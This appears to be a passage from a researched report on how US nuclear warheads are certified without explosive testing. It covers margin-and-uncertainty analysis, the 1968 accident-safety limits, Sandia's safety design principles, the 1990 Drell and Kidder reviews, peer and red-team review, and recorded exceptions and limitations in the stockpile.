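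Use of QMU then grew, and by January 2009 NNSA was calling it its principal technique for assessing and certifying the stockpile. Alvin (2010) wrote in *Quantification of margins and uncertainty for risk-informed decision analysis* that NNSA's laboratories were applying it, in different ways, to a wide range of issues "from performance to safety". Livermore describes it in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* as a principal measure of how nuclear weapons perform, and mainly as an assessment of physics. Because the annual letters are classified, the public can't tell how many gates now have a ratio or how close any of those ratios is to 1.

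The plutonium lifetimes that the laboratories estimated in 2006 are the ages at which a primary's confidence ratio would fall to one. Goodwin and Juzaitis required a ratio well above one, so by their standard a director would have to act before the pit reached its estimated lifetime.

### The failure mode that nobody listed

A confidence ratio can be calculated only for a failure that somebody has thought of. An engineer may correctly calculate good ratios for an engine's spark, fuel supply and timing, but the engine will still stop if water has collected in the fuel tank, a possibility nobody listed.

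Goodwin and Juzaitis called these "unknown unknowns" the most daunting problem and wrote that history suggested a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They proposed studying past test surprises and having outsiders, including red teams, challenge the list. Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to collect failures and unexpected results from nuclear tests in a searchable database and use it to train new designers.

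The two reviews differed on how serious it was that QMU could miss a failure mode entirely. Eardley and colleagues accepted that it could, but did not want this to paralyse the programme. They thought designers understood nuclear weapons well enough that few kinds of failure would be completely new to them. They also thought that anyone who insisted on ruling out unknown unknowns would accept only a return to testing. They worried more that experienced designers would retire without passing on what they knew. The Shuttle crashes partly support that emphasis, because NASA's experts had known about the risks and chosen to ignore them.

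The National Research Council warned that if the laboratories applied an incomplete version of QMU blindly, they would be more likely to miss another way the weapon could fail, or could even hide it. A laboratory might change the design to improve the ratio for a known problem, and the change could create a new problem that was not on the list. The council's example was a change that increases the margin in yield but makes the warhead less safe in an accident.

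## Showing that an accident will not cause a nuclear explosion

The laboratories use QMU mainly to show that a warhead will work when the military fires it, but they must also show that it will not cause a nuclear explosion if the aircraft carrying it crashes and burns. An accident can set off the warhead's high explosive and scatter plutonium, as happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. No American weapon has produced a nuclear yield by accident, but a nuclear explosion would do so much harm that the government requires its probability to be far lower than anyone could measure.

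### The limits set in 1968

Early attempts to choose an acceptable risk gave very different answers. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, some agencies were calculating the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that figure by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

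In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, settled the matter with three limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them:

- **Normal conditions:** the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 1 billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- **Accidents:** the same chance must not exceed 1 in 1 million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.
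- **One-point safety:** if the high explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in 1 million.

Normal conditions are those in which the warhead must stay fully reliable. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire, it only has to stay safe. The limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply until the warhead receives the signal that begins arming it. The one-point limit covers a crash or fire that sets off the explosive directly, without the firing system. A warhead must meet this limit through its basic nuclear design, without an added safety device.

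The accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so the military can't meet it by making crashes rarer. All three limits are per warhead, so if 10,000 warheads only just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that at least one would explode during its lifetime would be about 1 in 100,000.

The limits are still in force, with minor changes in wording. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, quotes the Energy Department's version, which has the same figures but refers to "credible" accidents. According to Donnell, the department has no design requirement for an accident that sets off the explosive at several points at once, although designers must evaluate that possibility.

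### Why trials cannot prove them

Suppose engineers put *n* warheads through the same accident and none explodes. If the true chance of an explosion is *p*, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that governs sampling for defects. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than 1 in 1 million, they need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5% when *p* is exactly 1 in 1 million:

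n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000

As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the risk.

| Clean trials | Comparison | Upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | American nuclear weapon accidents, by Donnell's count | 9% |
| 1,054 | All American nuclear tests | 0.3% |
| 3 million | | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | | 1 in 1 billion |

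Even if the United States had used all its nuclear tests to stage accidents, and none had produced a nuclear yield, the results could not have ruled out a risk about 2,800 times the accident limit.

The record of real accidents is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Until the late 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, which means many early accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Some later accidents involved several weapons. In 1964, for example, a B-58 bomber carrying five slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Even if each weapon is counted separately, the number of relevant cases is far smaller than three million.

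More trials would not solve the whole problem, because accidents differ. Three million identical fires would show that the warhead was safe in that fire, but not in a crash followed by a fire. Donnell adds that such tests would be prohibitively expensive and that no facilities exist for them. He concludes that no number of destructive tests could be enough, given the uncertainty about possible accidents. In the 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee, physicists agreed that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that a warhead met the limits in all circumstances. They saw "nothing magic" in the exact figures and thought it more important to have good grounds for confidence that a warhead met them.

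### Sandia's argument from design

The present approach was a response to accidents in which older safety devices performed poorly. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One came down by parachute, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety devices, partly because an accidental drop creates almost the same conditions as a deliberate one. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

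In the late 1960s Sandia set up a safety department, which soon concluded that it could not calculate meaningful probabilities for existing weapons because nobody knew how their safety components would behave in most accidents. Designers had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. When the engineers heated and damaged real components, many of these assumptions proved false. They collected the charred circuit boards in a "burned board room" to show managers and visiting defence officials.

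Sandia's answer was to design weapons whose behaviour in an accident engineers could predict without knowing exactly what the accident would be. It rests on three principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep energy that could cause a detonation away from the parts that a detonation needs.
- **Incompatibility:** the way through the barriers opens only to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate.
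- **Inoperability:** if an accident is severe enough to break the barriers, it first permanently disables some part without which the weapon cannot detonate.

For comparison, suppose an electric heater has insulation that keeps out stray current up to 300°C and a fuse that melts at 150°C, without which the heater can't work. In a house fire, the fuse will have melted before the insulation fails, so stray current can't turn the heater on. To show this, an engineer needs the two temperatures, which she can measure on a bench, and good reason to believe that the fuse and the insulation will heat up together. She doesn't need to know how the fire started or how long it will burn.

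The safety argument for a warhead has the same structure. Engineers can burn, crush or strike its parts separately, or expose them to stray electricity, such as that from lightning. Where possible, they rely on basic physical properties, such as a material's melting point, because these vary little from one accident to another. They also use computer models of the whole weapon and "fault trees", diagrams that show which combinations of failures could cause a detonation. Since testing a part under accident conditions usually destroys it, the laboratories impose extra controls on the design, materials and manufacture of the parts that matter most for safety.

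To reach 1 in 1 million, designers combine independent safety subsystems. If each of two subsystems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1 million. With three such subsystems, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in 1 billion.

Engineers would need only about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a figure of 1 in 1,000 for one part, compared with three million for the whole warhead. That is still a lot of destructive tests to run for each part and each kind of accident, so engineers also rely on analysis and knowledge of the materials to support the figure.

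### How the argument could fail

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each subsystem fails in 1 accident in 1,000, but an accident violent enough to defeat the first also defeats the second one time in ten. The chance that both fail is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit. Testing each subsystem alone would not reveal this dependence. To rule out a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by trial, engineers would need to test both subsystems together about 30,000 times without a joint failure.

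The Goldsboro accident showed how one event can defeat several safeguards. Subsystems can also depend on the same mistaken design assumption. Weaver warns that designers find it harder to keep subsystems independent as a weapon becomes more complex.

Sandia's approach should protect against unexpected accidents better than a list of anticipated ones would, because it only requires the parts to fail in a safe order. But designers can establish that order only for the kinds of stress they have considered. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and discovered that a fire had burned there five days earlier. Hydrogen from a battery charger, poor ventilation, a power interruption, a flammable shotgun case and duct tape on the missile's cables had all contributed. The warhead was undamaged, but probably no one would have listed that combination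 in advance. The accident limit also leaves room for error because it applies to "credible" accidents, and somebody has to decide which ones those are.

Human error is even harder to include in the calculation. Walske's accident limit covers malfunctioning components, not mistakes by crews. On the older bombs, a crew member could enable a safety switch by bumping its control, and Jones found that some weapons had flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. In 1980 a repairman at a Titan missile silo in Arkansas dropped a wrench socket, which punctured the missile's fuel tank. The fuel exploded more than eight hours later and killed one person, but the warhead survived intact. No accidental nuclear detonation has occurred, but Rowan stresses in *A Perfect Record* that no set of technologies and procedures can fully eliminate the risk.

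Designers can also make mistakes, particularly when they inherit a weapon without knowing the reasons for its design. Work on new weapons stopped in the early 1990s, and the engineers who later redesigned the W76 missile warhead had to find out why their predecessors had made certain safety choices.

Each added safeguard could also stop the weapon from working when the military wants it to. In the late 1950s, the Army resisted extra safety devices on missile warheads for this reason. Sandia's enhanced nuclear detonation safety system first entered the stockpile in 1977, but in 1990 only about half of the weapons had it.

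### What the Drell panel found in 1990

In February 1990 the directors of the two design laboratories raised safety concerns at a congressional hearing. In May, Energy Department officials assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that all the weapons were now safe, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that the three laboratory directors' testimony undercut this claim. The House committee appointed the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to investigate.

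The panel's most important finding was that the two-dimensional simulations behind earlier safety judgements had been inadequate and in some cases misleading. Faster computers had recently allowed the laboratories to simulate in three dimensions how an accident might start a detonation, and the new simulations exposed the problem. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the laboratories had believed. The panel discussed the individual weapons in a classified section, so the public does not know how large the revised risks were.

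Some of the affected weapons are publicly known. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1990 reply to a congressman's questions, Kidder wrote that three types of nuclear artillery shell did not fully meet the safety requirements. A modification could fix them without nuclear tests, and he understood that other measures had made them safe in the meantime. One type, the W79, had entered the stockpile in 1980, twelve years after Walske set the limits, so the laboratories presumably believed then that it met them. The shells had not deteriorated, and nobody could have found the problem by counting accidents, because no accident had ever caused a nuclear yield.

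The panel also found that the government had been slow to act on known problems. People had raised concerns since 1974 about the SRAM-A, a bomber-launched missile whose warhead lacked modern electrical safety features, but the Defense Department kept it on alert aircraft until June 1990. For some other weapons, the laboratories still lacked the data for a credible safety analysis. When a weapon's safety was in dispute, the panel wanted officials to have to prove it safe rather than accept a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe".

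The panel recommended Sandia's electrical safety system for every weapon. For bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, it also recommended two features that mainly reduce the danger of scattering plutonium. One is insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire. The other is a fire-resistant pit, which can contain molten plutonium in an aircraft fuel fire for several hours. The panel also proposed independent red teams, with direct access to senior officials, to find dangers that designers had overlooked.

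The W88 warhead for the Trident II submarine missile was a harder case because it used conventional explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. When officials made these choices in 1983, they judged the safety benefit of insensitive explosive to be minor, because submarine missiles are kept in isolated and well-protected places. Switching to insensitive explosive would have meant a lower yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The panel thought that the end of the Cold War and the new doubts about the calculations justified reconsidering the decision, and it called for an immediate policy review.

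### Kidder's assessment and the response

President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told members of Congress in July 1990 that the safety problems showed why nuclear testing had to continue. Several of them then asked Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, for a second opinion. In his July 1991 report, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991), he graded each warhead type from A to D, mainly on whether it had modern electrical safety, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit. He did not try to estimate the probability of an explosion. A warhead with a low grade lacked modern features, but it was not necessarily unsafe or outside Walske's limits.

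Kidder found that safety problems generally came from a warhead's design, not ageing. Corrosion and decaying plastics mostly affected reliability. The explosive in the W68 submarine missile warhead, for example, deteriorated so badly that every warhead needed rebuilding, but the warheads remained safe. If he was right, surveillance is as poor at finding safety problems as it is at finding other hidden design flaws.

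He disagreed with the panel about fire-resistant pits. Adding them to existing bombs and cruise missiles would mean rebuilding many weapons and conducting at least one nuclear test for each of five types. He preferred to keep these weapons off aircraft in peacetime, since aircraft had been involved in 84% of nuclear weapon accidents. He also pointed out that the panel had largely overlooked the older W76 submarine warhead, which raised essentially the same concerns as the W88 and was deployed in far greater numbers.

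Kidder estimated that 10 to 20 nuclear tests would be enough to bring the remaining stockpile up to modern standards if the military retired its older weapons as planned. By then the Navy had acted on one of the panel's concerns by beginning to load Trident missiles into their launch tubes before attaching the warheads, so an accident during loading could no longer set the warheads off.

Much larger changes followed on 27 September 1991, when President Bush announced cuts to the nuclear arsenal. The artillery shells were to be stored and then destroyed, and bombers would no longer stand alert with nuclear weapons aboard. Kidder reviewed the effects that December in an update, also called *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991). Once the retirements were complete, only three warhead types would lack insensitive explosive: the W76, the W88 and the W78, which the Air Force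 used on Minuteman missiles. He now estimated that upgrading all three would take 11 to 13 tests, and that upgrading only the W78 would take 3 to 4.

In 1992 Congress allowed 15 tests, which would have been enough to cover these estimates, but they never took place. All three types were still in the stockpile in 2021. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review by the advocacy organization Los Alamos Study Group, concluded that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns and that the remaining arsenal was fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions, though some risk of scattering plutonium would always remain. According to Weaver, specialists at a 2012 workshop were generally more worried about the security and control of nuclear weapons than about accidents.

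The end of testing took away the most direct check on one-point safety. Before 1992, designers used computer simulations to find the point where detonating the explosive would be most dangerous, then set it off there in a nuclear test. If the yield was negligible, they had good reason to expect the same at every other point, without running a million trials. Kidder considered the simulations of 1991 "still too rudimentary" to certify a warhead without the test.

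He suggested that very small experiments could serve instead. Los Alamos had done 35 of them during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and the largest released nuclear energy equal to less than half a pound of high explosive. But the zero-yield policy now rules out such experiments, so the laboratories have to check one-point safety calculations against old nuclear tests and new non-nuclear or subcritical experiments, as they do with their other simulations.

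## Who checks the directors' conclusions

Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, weapon designers have had to depend on other experts, rather than tests, to show them when they are wrong. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally before 1992, mainly because they had tests to rely on. By 2015 each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, ranging from casual consultations with colleagues to formal inquiries. About half involved nobody from outside the laboratory.

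Three groups examine the warheads every year and advise the officials who sign the annual letters.

| Group | Who sets it up | What it works from | Its own technical work | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | The laboratory director | Draft reports, interviews and briefings | No experiments or data-gathering, as of 2006 | The director |
| Dual validation team | NNSA, using experts from the rival design laboratory | All inspection and nuclear test data | Its own simulations | The director responsible for the warhead |
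| Stockpile Assessment Team | Strategic Command | Briefings at a yearly conference | A judgement based on the briefings | The commander, then both departments |

### Red teams

When Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed QMU in 2003, they described a red team as "an entirely separate team" that could question everything the designers had done. Unlike ordinary peer reviewers, its members "can initiate and do their own work" and try other approaches to a problem. But GAO found that the red teams for the 2005 and 2006 assessments had no separate budgets and no resources to run experiments or collect data. The teams questioned the people responsible for the technical reports and made recommendations to the director.

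Both accounts may be accurate, because Goodwin and Juzaitis were describing how to check a new certification method, while GAO was describing the teams that Congress had required for the annual assessment. The law requires much less of a red team than Goodwin and Juzaitis did, and it does not guarantee the team any data, computing time or experiments.

A red team can find missing evidence and weak reasoning, but it could easily miss a wrong number in a calculation that looks sensible. If the designers have used a wrong value for the strength of plutonium, for example, the team can ask where the value came from and whether anyone has measured it under the right conditions. If the answer is plausible, the team has no way to check further by rerunning the simulation with another value to see how much the yield changes.

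Red teams had considerable freedom to ask questions. Members could interview employees without first telling the laboratory's managers. Some members were retired laboratory staff, which officials thought made them more independent. Retired designers no longer depend on the laboratory for promotion, but they may have helped develop the methods under review. A laboratory's own experts can also serve on its red team. Shalles lists Los Alamos specialists as members of the Los Alamos team.

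A Los Alamos official told GAO that only the laboratory's director and senior weapons managers saw the teams' findings there, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff.

### Dual validation by the rival laboratory

The laboratories tried a thorough version of dual validation in 1996 and 1997, on the W76 submarine missile warhead. One team came from Livermore and Sandia's California branch, the other from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico branch. Each team separately studied the warhead's design, test history and inspection record and judged whether it still met its military requirements. The exercise helped identify which parts needed replacing, and the National Academies credit it with shaping the procedure for later refurbishments. The laboratories then dropped this approach in favour of smaller, less formal reviews, which were considered less cumbersome.

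In 2008 NNSA and the directors of the two design laboratories started a new version, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Congress backed it the following year by authorising dual validation teams, which the laboratories now call independent nuclear weapons assessment teams. Lobsenz reported in the trade newsletter Defense Daily that the legislators who negotiated the final bill had wanted to require dual validation but agreed to wait for reviews of the cost.

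Dual validation teams are still optional. In the statutory text that PolicyRisk reproduces, NNSA's administrator "may" establish them, whereas each director "shall" use a red team. But a dual validation team has much stronger powers than a red team. It must have access to the inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, run its own calculations and pursue its own experiments.

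NNSA and the laboratories have used the power. By 2020, for example, four Livermore teams were evaluating Los Alamos weapons. Such teams simulate each warhead with their own laboratory's models and compare the results with the military's requirements. They concentrate on nuclear performance, though they may also look at materials or engineering. Public accounts don't make clear whether they run the experiments that the law calls for.

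The director under review has some control over the process because he or she specifies the issues for the other laboratory's team to assess. The Livermore teams brief the director of Los Alamos in August, but they deliver their final written reports in December, after the director has signed the annual letter. The summary that goes to the President must therefore rely on the briefings and preliminary reports.

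The National Academies thought this privacy helped. No funding depends on the results, and neither laboratory wins or loses, so the teams can discuss mistakes constructively. The two laboratories had a much worse experience with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a design contest in the 2000s for a warhead that would be easier to build and certify without tests. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting with officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but it left the laboratories resentful, and they still mistrusted NNSA in 2015. Private review probably does produce franker criticism, but the President and Congress normally see only the director's summary of it.

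### Strategic Command's advisers

The commander of Strategic Command bases his assessment largely on the advice of the Stockpile Assessment Team, which holds a conference lasting about a week each June. Officials told GAO that this was the only time all the organisations involved in the assessment met to discuss each weapon at a technical level.

The team tells the participants beforehand what to cover, so an organisation can't simply leave a weak point out of its briefing. In 2006 it asked the laboratories about each warhead's safety, performance and likely future condition. NNSA had to explain how it would make up for shortfalls in work such as surveillance, and the design laboratories had to report on QMU and their study of plutonium ageing. The Air Force and Navy had to cover any problems in their missiles and aircraft that might affect a warhead.

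Afterwards the team writes its own report on each warhead type. The report describes the team's confidence in the warhead in words, not probabilities. It also says whether the team thinks a return to testing is warranted and where the team disagrees with the laboratories or NNSA. The National Academies found that this review lacked the technical depth of true peer review, but said it had identified subjects that needed more research or closer inspection. Committee members who had been involved in the review, and so were not neutral, considered it very valuable.

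In the 2005 reports, the design laboratories' directors disagreed with each other about their scientific tools, and the commander disagreed with the directors about future testing. These disagreements suggest that the officials were willing to contradict each other. GAO did not disclose which side was more pessimistic in either case, and neither disagreement, as GAO described it, concerned a fault in a particular warhead. The commander's disagreement is the better evidence of independence, because he reached a different conclusion from the directors even though his advisers included retired laboratory staff.

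Starting with the 2006 cycle, the directors of the two design laboratories also heard their staffs' technical briefings together, which let them question each other's evidence before writing their own letters.

### Reviewers from outside the programme

JASON and the National Academies take no part in the yearly cycle. The government asks them to study particular problems, and they can spend much longer on each one. Their criticism can change what the government does, as JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium ageing did. But JASON's findings go to the government first, and the public may see only a summary.

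Congress ordered the National Academies' 2015 study of peer review at the three weapons laboratories. The study committee visited all three and concluded that their reviews were mostly "healthy and robust." All 14 members agreed with the report, but its co-chairs acknowledged that some of the outside experts who reviewed the draft had not fully supported the conclusions, according to the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016). The Academies keep those experts' comments confidential.

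Two of the study's examples show why people from outside the laboratories are useful. In the first, Sandia's internal reviews missed a mathematical error its staff had made about a signal in a warhead's safety design. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapon systems, found the error, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In the second, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested an approach that improved their understanding, and both laboratories adopted it.

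Sandia has a particular need for outside experts because no other American laboratory designs the full range of non-nuclear components. Its Independent Surety Assessment team reports to Sandia's director and is separate from the groups it reviews, but all its members come from Sandia. The committee found that outside experts only occasionally joined Sandia's reviews of components and subsystems. It urged Sandia to use them more, as Sandia's new guidance already required.

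Reviewers' findings do not always lead to a fix. In one Sandia case, their findings about a deteriorating part were not solid enough to persuade the production team to spend money on a full solution. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy decided not to follow the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

A National Academies committee knew of few cases in which peer review had led to a major change of course. It attributed this partly to the quality of the laboratories' work and partly to designers often finding their own mistakes while preparing for a review. The committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear examples. This is weak evidence that such misses are rare, because an error in a nuclear explosive package may never come to light if both the designers and the reviewers miss it. However, the committee pointed out that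 nuclear tests would have caught few if any of the problems the reviewers did find. A test shows whether a device worked, but it often doesn't show why.

### Are two design laboratories worth the cost?

No simulation of a nuclear explosive package is perfect, so it helps that Los Alamos and Livermore have separate codes. They have also used different equations of state for plutonium, the formulas that relate its pressure, density and temperature. Albright (2012), then Livermore's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that these independent capabilities were among the pillars of stockpile stewardship.

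When the two laboratories agree, both can be more confident in their conclusions. A disagreement means that at least one is wrong, and they have to find out why. For example, they disagreed for years about plutonium's equation of state, then compared in detail how well each approach fitted the data. The comparison settled some of the differences and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations.

Paul Peercy, one of the study's co-chairs, told the House committee that the laboratories began reviewing each other's designs much more after Livermore's first three nuclear tests failed. In 2001 Livermore took on refurbishing the W80, a Los Alamos design, so it had to study the warhead thoroughly. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times.

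A second laboratory helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each laboratory would miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if shared training causes the second laboratory to miss 80% of the errors the first one misses, both will miss it 16% of the time.

The public can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth, but the laboratories have a lot in common. They check their codes against the same archive of nuclear tests, and staff and managers move between them. Anastasio, as director of Los Alamos, told senators that he had signed eight annual assessment letters in total at the two design laboratories. That experience helps a director compare the laboratories' methods, but he also brings habits and assumptions from one to the other.

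The Energy Department has encouraged the laboratories to cooperate more, including by sharing codes. Representative Jim Cooper asked whether peer review would suffer if the same people sat on both laboratories' boards. The study's co-chairs replied that the laboratories would stay independent as long as each director remained vigilant. This seems a weak safeguard, since the directors come from the same small community as everyone else involved.

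The National Academies accepted that keeping two independent capabilities costs more, but judged that the benefits were likely to outweigh the cost. Nobody can check that judgment by counting the errors the second laboratory has prevented. The plutonium example suggests that the laboratories should keep their separate codes. Sharing codes might save money, but the government would still pay for two laboratories while losing much of the reason to have both.

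### Losing the people who saw the tests

Neither laboratory can make up for the other's loss of experience when both are losing it. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of design laboratory staff with hands-on experience of weapon design or nuclear testing to fall to zero "in the next decade or so". These people had seen a prediction that their colleagues believed turn out to be wrong.

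Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. At the hearing, Jill Dahlburg, the study's other co-chair, compared it to cooking. Someone who has never cooked can follow a recipe or watch a video and still get a poor result. Learning what "a pinch of salt" means is much easier in the kitchen with an experienced cook. The laboratories have plenty of written records in their archives, as Cooper pointed out, but fewer and fewer people with hands-on experience.

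Review depends on tacit knowledge too. The National Academies thought that designers preparing for a review might be more likely than the reviewers to notice a mistake, often because images from a simulation "do not seem quite right". To notice this, a designer needs a good sense of what a correct image looks like. If the designers and reviewers have both learned mainly from simulations, they may be convinced by the same wrong image.

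The committee wanted the laboratories to write down more of what they had learned about reviewing. Apart from major reviews, such as those for the annual assessment, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to include or what to do with the findings. Short guidance could preserve some lessons from the testing era, though not those that can't be put into words.

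The committee proposed that laboratory teams practice by competing to design a new nuclear device, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter the stockpile. The United States had held no full design competition for nuclear explosive packages since 1992. The co-chairs imagined that each competition would involve a few dozen laboratory staff, with more in the first year, and that NNSA would start a new one about every five years.

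Cooper doubted that such an exercise could be "real without it being real", and he worried that other countries would see it as a threat. The physicists Richard Garwin and Roy Schwitters also submitted comments, and Peercy acknowledged that they disagreed with the report. Peercy defended the competitions by arguing that designers who don't fully understand the physics cannot know whether a new design will work. A prototype would show whether the plants can build the device and whether its non-nuclear parts work together, but not whether it would produce its intended yield.

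Ten years later, Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, still thought that warhead developers depended too much on simulation. He argued that inexperienced designers needed more experiments to develop their judgement. Hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments can provide some of that experience, because designers can test their predictions against a real implosion, but they can't show how a full nuclear explosion might differ from what designers expect.

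Retired experts on the red teams and Strategic Command's advisory team can bring some test experience to the reviews for a while after the laboratories' permanent staff no longer have any. But the advisory team recruits mainly from retired specialists, so eventually its members won't have seen a nuclear test either.

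## Choosing between repair, restriction, retirement and an explosive test

When inspectors, designers or reviewers find a fault in a warhead, NNSA and the military can replace the bad part, refurbish all warheads of that type, restrict how crews store or use the warheads, accept that they fall short of a requirement, or retire them. The directors can also say that only an explosive test would settle the matter, but no president has ordered one since 1992.

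The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, needed several of these remedies in the 1960s. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) tells its history from inside Livermore, the laboratory that designed it. Maintenance crews found corrosion in the nuclear material, so designers used a nuclear test to set an acceptable limit, and the worst warheads were removed from the stockpile. Later, a mechanical safety device began to jam, which turned a growing share of the warheads into duds. Engineers found no practical way to repair the device, so they replaced the entire primary and certified the change with another nuclear test. The laboratories can still use the same remedies, but they now have to justify each one without a nuclear test.

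### Living with a known shortfall

Crews replace "limited-life" components on a schedule and can replace one sooner if it runs down faster than expected. They can reach other faulty parts only by rebuilding the warhead, so NNSA records the shortfall in the warhead's major assembly release and the military works around it.

NNSA records two kinds of shortfall. An exception is a characteristic that does not meet a requirement in the military characteristics or the stockpile-to-target sequence. A limitation does not violate a requirement but significantly affects how the military stores, moves, handles or uses the weapon. In March 2023 GAO counted 60 exceptions and 30 limitations across the stockpile.

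| Category | Exceptions | Limitations | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 0 | The weapon misses a safety limit in some abnormal condition, or the laboratories can't show that it meets it |
| Operational considerations | 9 | 13 | The weapon falls short in particular environments, which may affect when the military can use it |
| Reliability | 10 | 5 | Components have aged, or limited testing has left too little information |
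| Performance | 8 | 5 | The assessed yield is below the requirement, always or in some circumstances |
| Aircraft compatibility | 2 | 4 | NNSA lacks information on whether the weapon suits its aircraft |
| Limited-life components | 1 | 3 | Crews must replace parts more often than the requirement says |

When a laboratory finds a shortfall in a weapon, it reports it to that weapon's Project Officers Group, and the two negotiate whether it belongs on this list as an exception or a limitation. The group then takes the shortfall to the Nuclear Weapons Council. The officials GAO interviewed said that none of the 90 was serious enough to take a weapon out of the stockpile.

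The officials were most concerned about the safety exceptions. One exception applies to every weapon in the stockpile and covers a specific combination of abnormal conditions that the public version doesn't identify. The Defense Department has accepted it because the conditions are unlikely to occur together. Project officers added that NNSA's models estimate the chance of a detonation assuming those conditions already exist, so the overall risk is lower.

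Their arithmetic is right, but the weapons still exceed the limit. Suppose the conditions have a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising during a warhead's lifetime, and would then cause a nuclear explosion 1 time in 100,000. The combined risk is 1 in 1 billion. But Walske set his accident limit of 1 in 1 million on the assumption that the accident had already happened, so the relevant risk is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. The rarity of the conditions is a reason to tolerate the exception, and the Defense Department is treating it as one.

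For other exceptions, the military has changed its procedures. Crews follow special protocols to keep electrical charges away from a weapon during maintenance. The Air Force has adjusted how it stores some weapons and how it arranges them on bombers and in silos, and NNSA built an adaptor to transport some weapons within their safety requirements. War planners can also assign a different weapon to a target if the first has a weakness that matters for that target.

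In 2012 GAO counted only 52 limitations, a category that then covered both kinds. The higher figure for 2023 doesn't show that the stockpile got worse. NNSA issues a separate release for a refurbished version and keeps the old release until it retires the last old warhead, so the W76-0 and its two successors can each carry the same exception. Better surveillance and modelling also reveal old weaknesses, and the military sometimes changes its requirements. Officials said the exceptions remaining from 2012 had not materially changed.

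GAO concluded that the exceptions and limitations do not constrain the Defense Department's ability to store, maintain or operate the weapons. GAO relied on the department's own documents and officials for this conclusion, and the details are in a classified annex. The conclusion also depends on having several weapon types to choose from. Strategic Command officials said in September 2022 that this flexibility may continue to decline as the stockpile ages, much as they had said for the 2012 report.

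### How refurbishment moves a warhead away from its tests

A life extension programme is the most thorough remedy short of a new warhead. It can take a decade or more and is meant to add 20 to 30 years to a warhead's service. Engineers also use it to remove exceptions. The W76 programmes removed some, and NNSA expected the B61-12 bomb programme to remove several and the W80-4 cruise-missile warhead programme to remove most or all of those on the W80-4's predecessor. NNSA avoided recording another exception for the W88 by adding work to that warhead's programme. The laboratories weigh each correction against its design cost, so they deliberately leave some exceptions in place during a refurbishment.

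Refurbishment also makes a warhead less like the one that designers exploded in Nevada. Miller and colleagues asked engineers from the aerospace industry and elsewhere about reopening old production lines, and heard that nobody had copied an old system exactly. Suppliers go out of business, batches of material differ, and new health rules forbid old processes. Written specifications are never complete, and plant workers fill the gaps with knowledge that nobody records.

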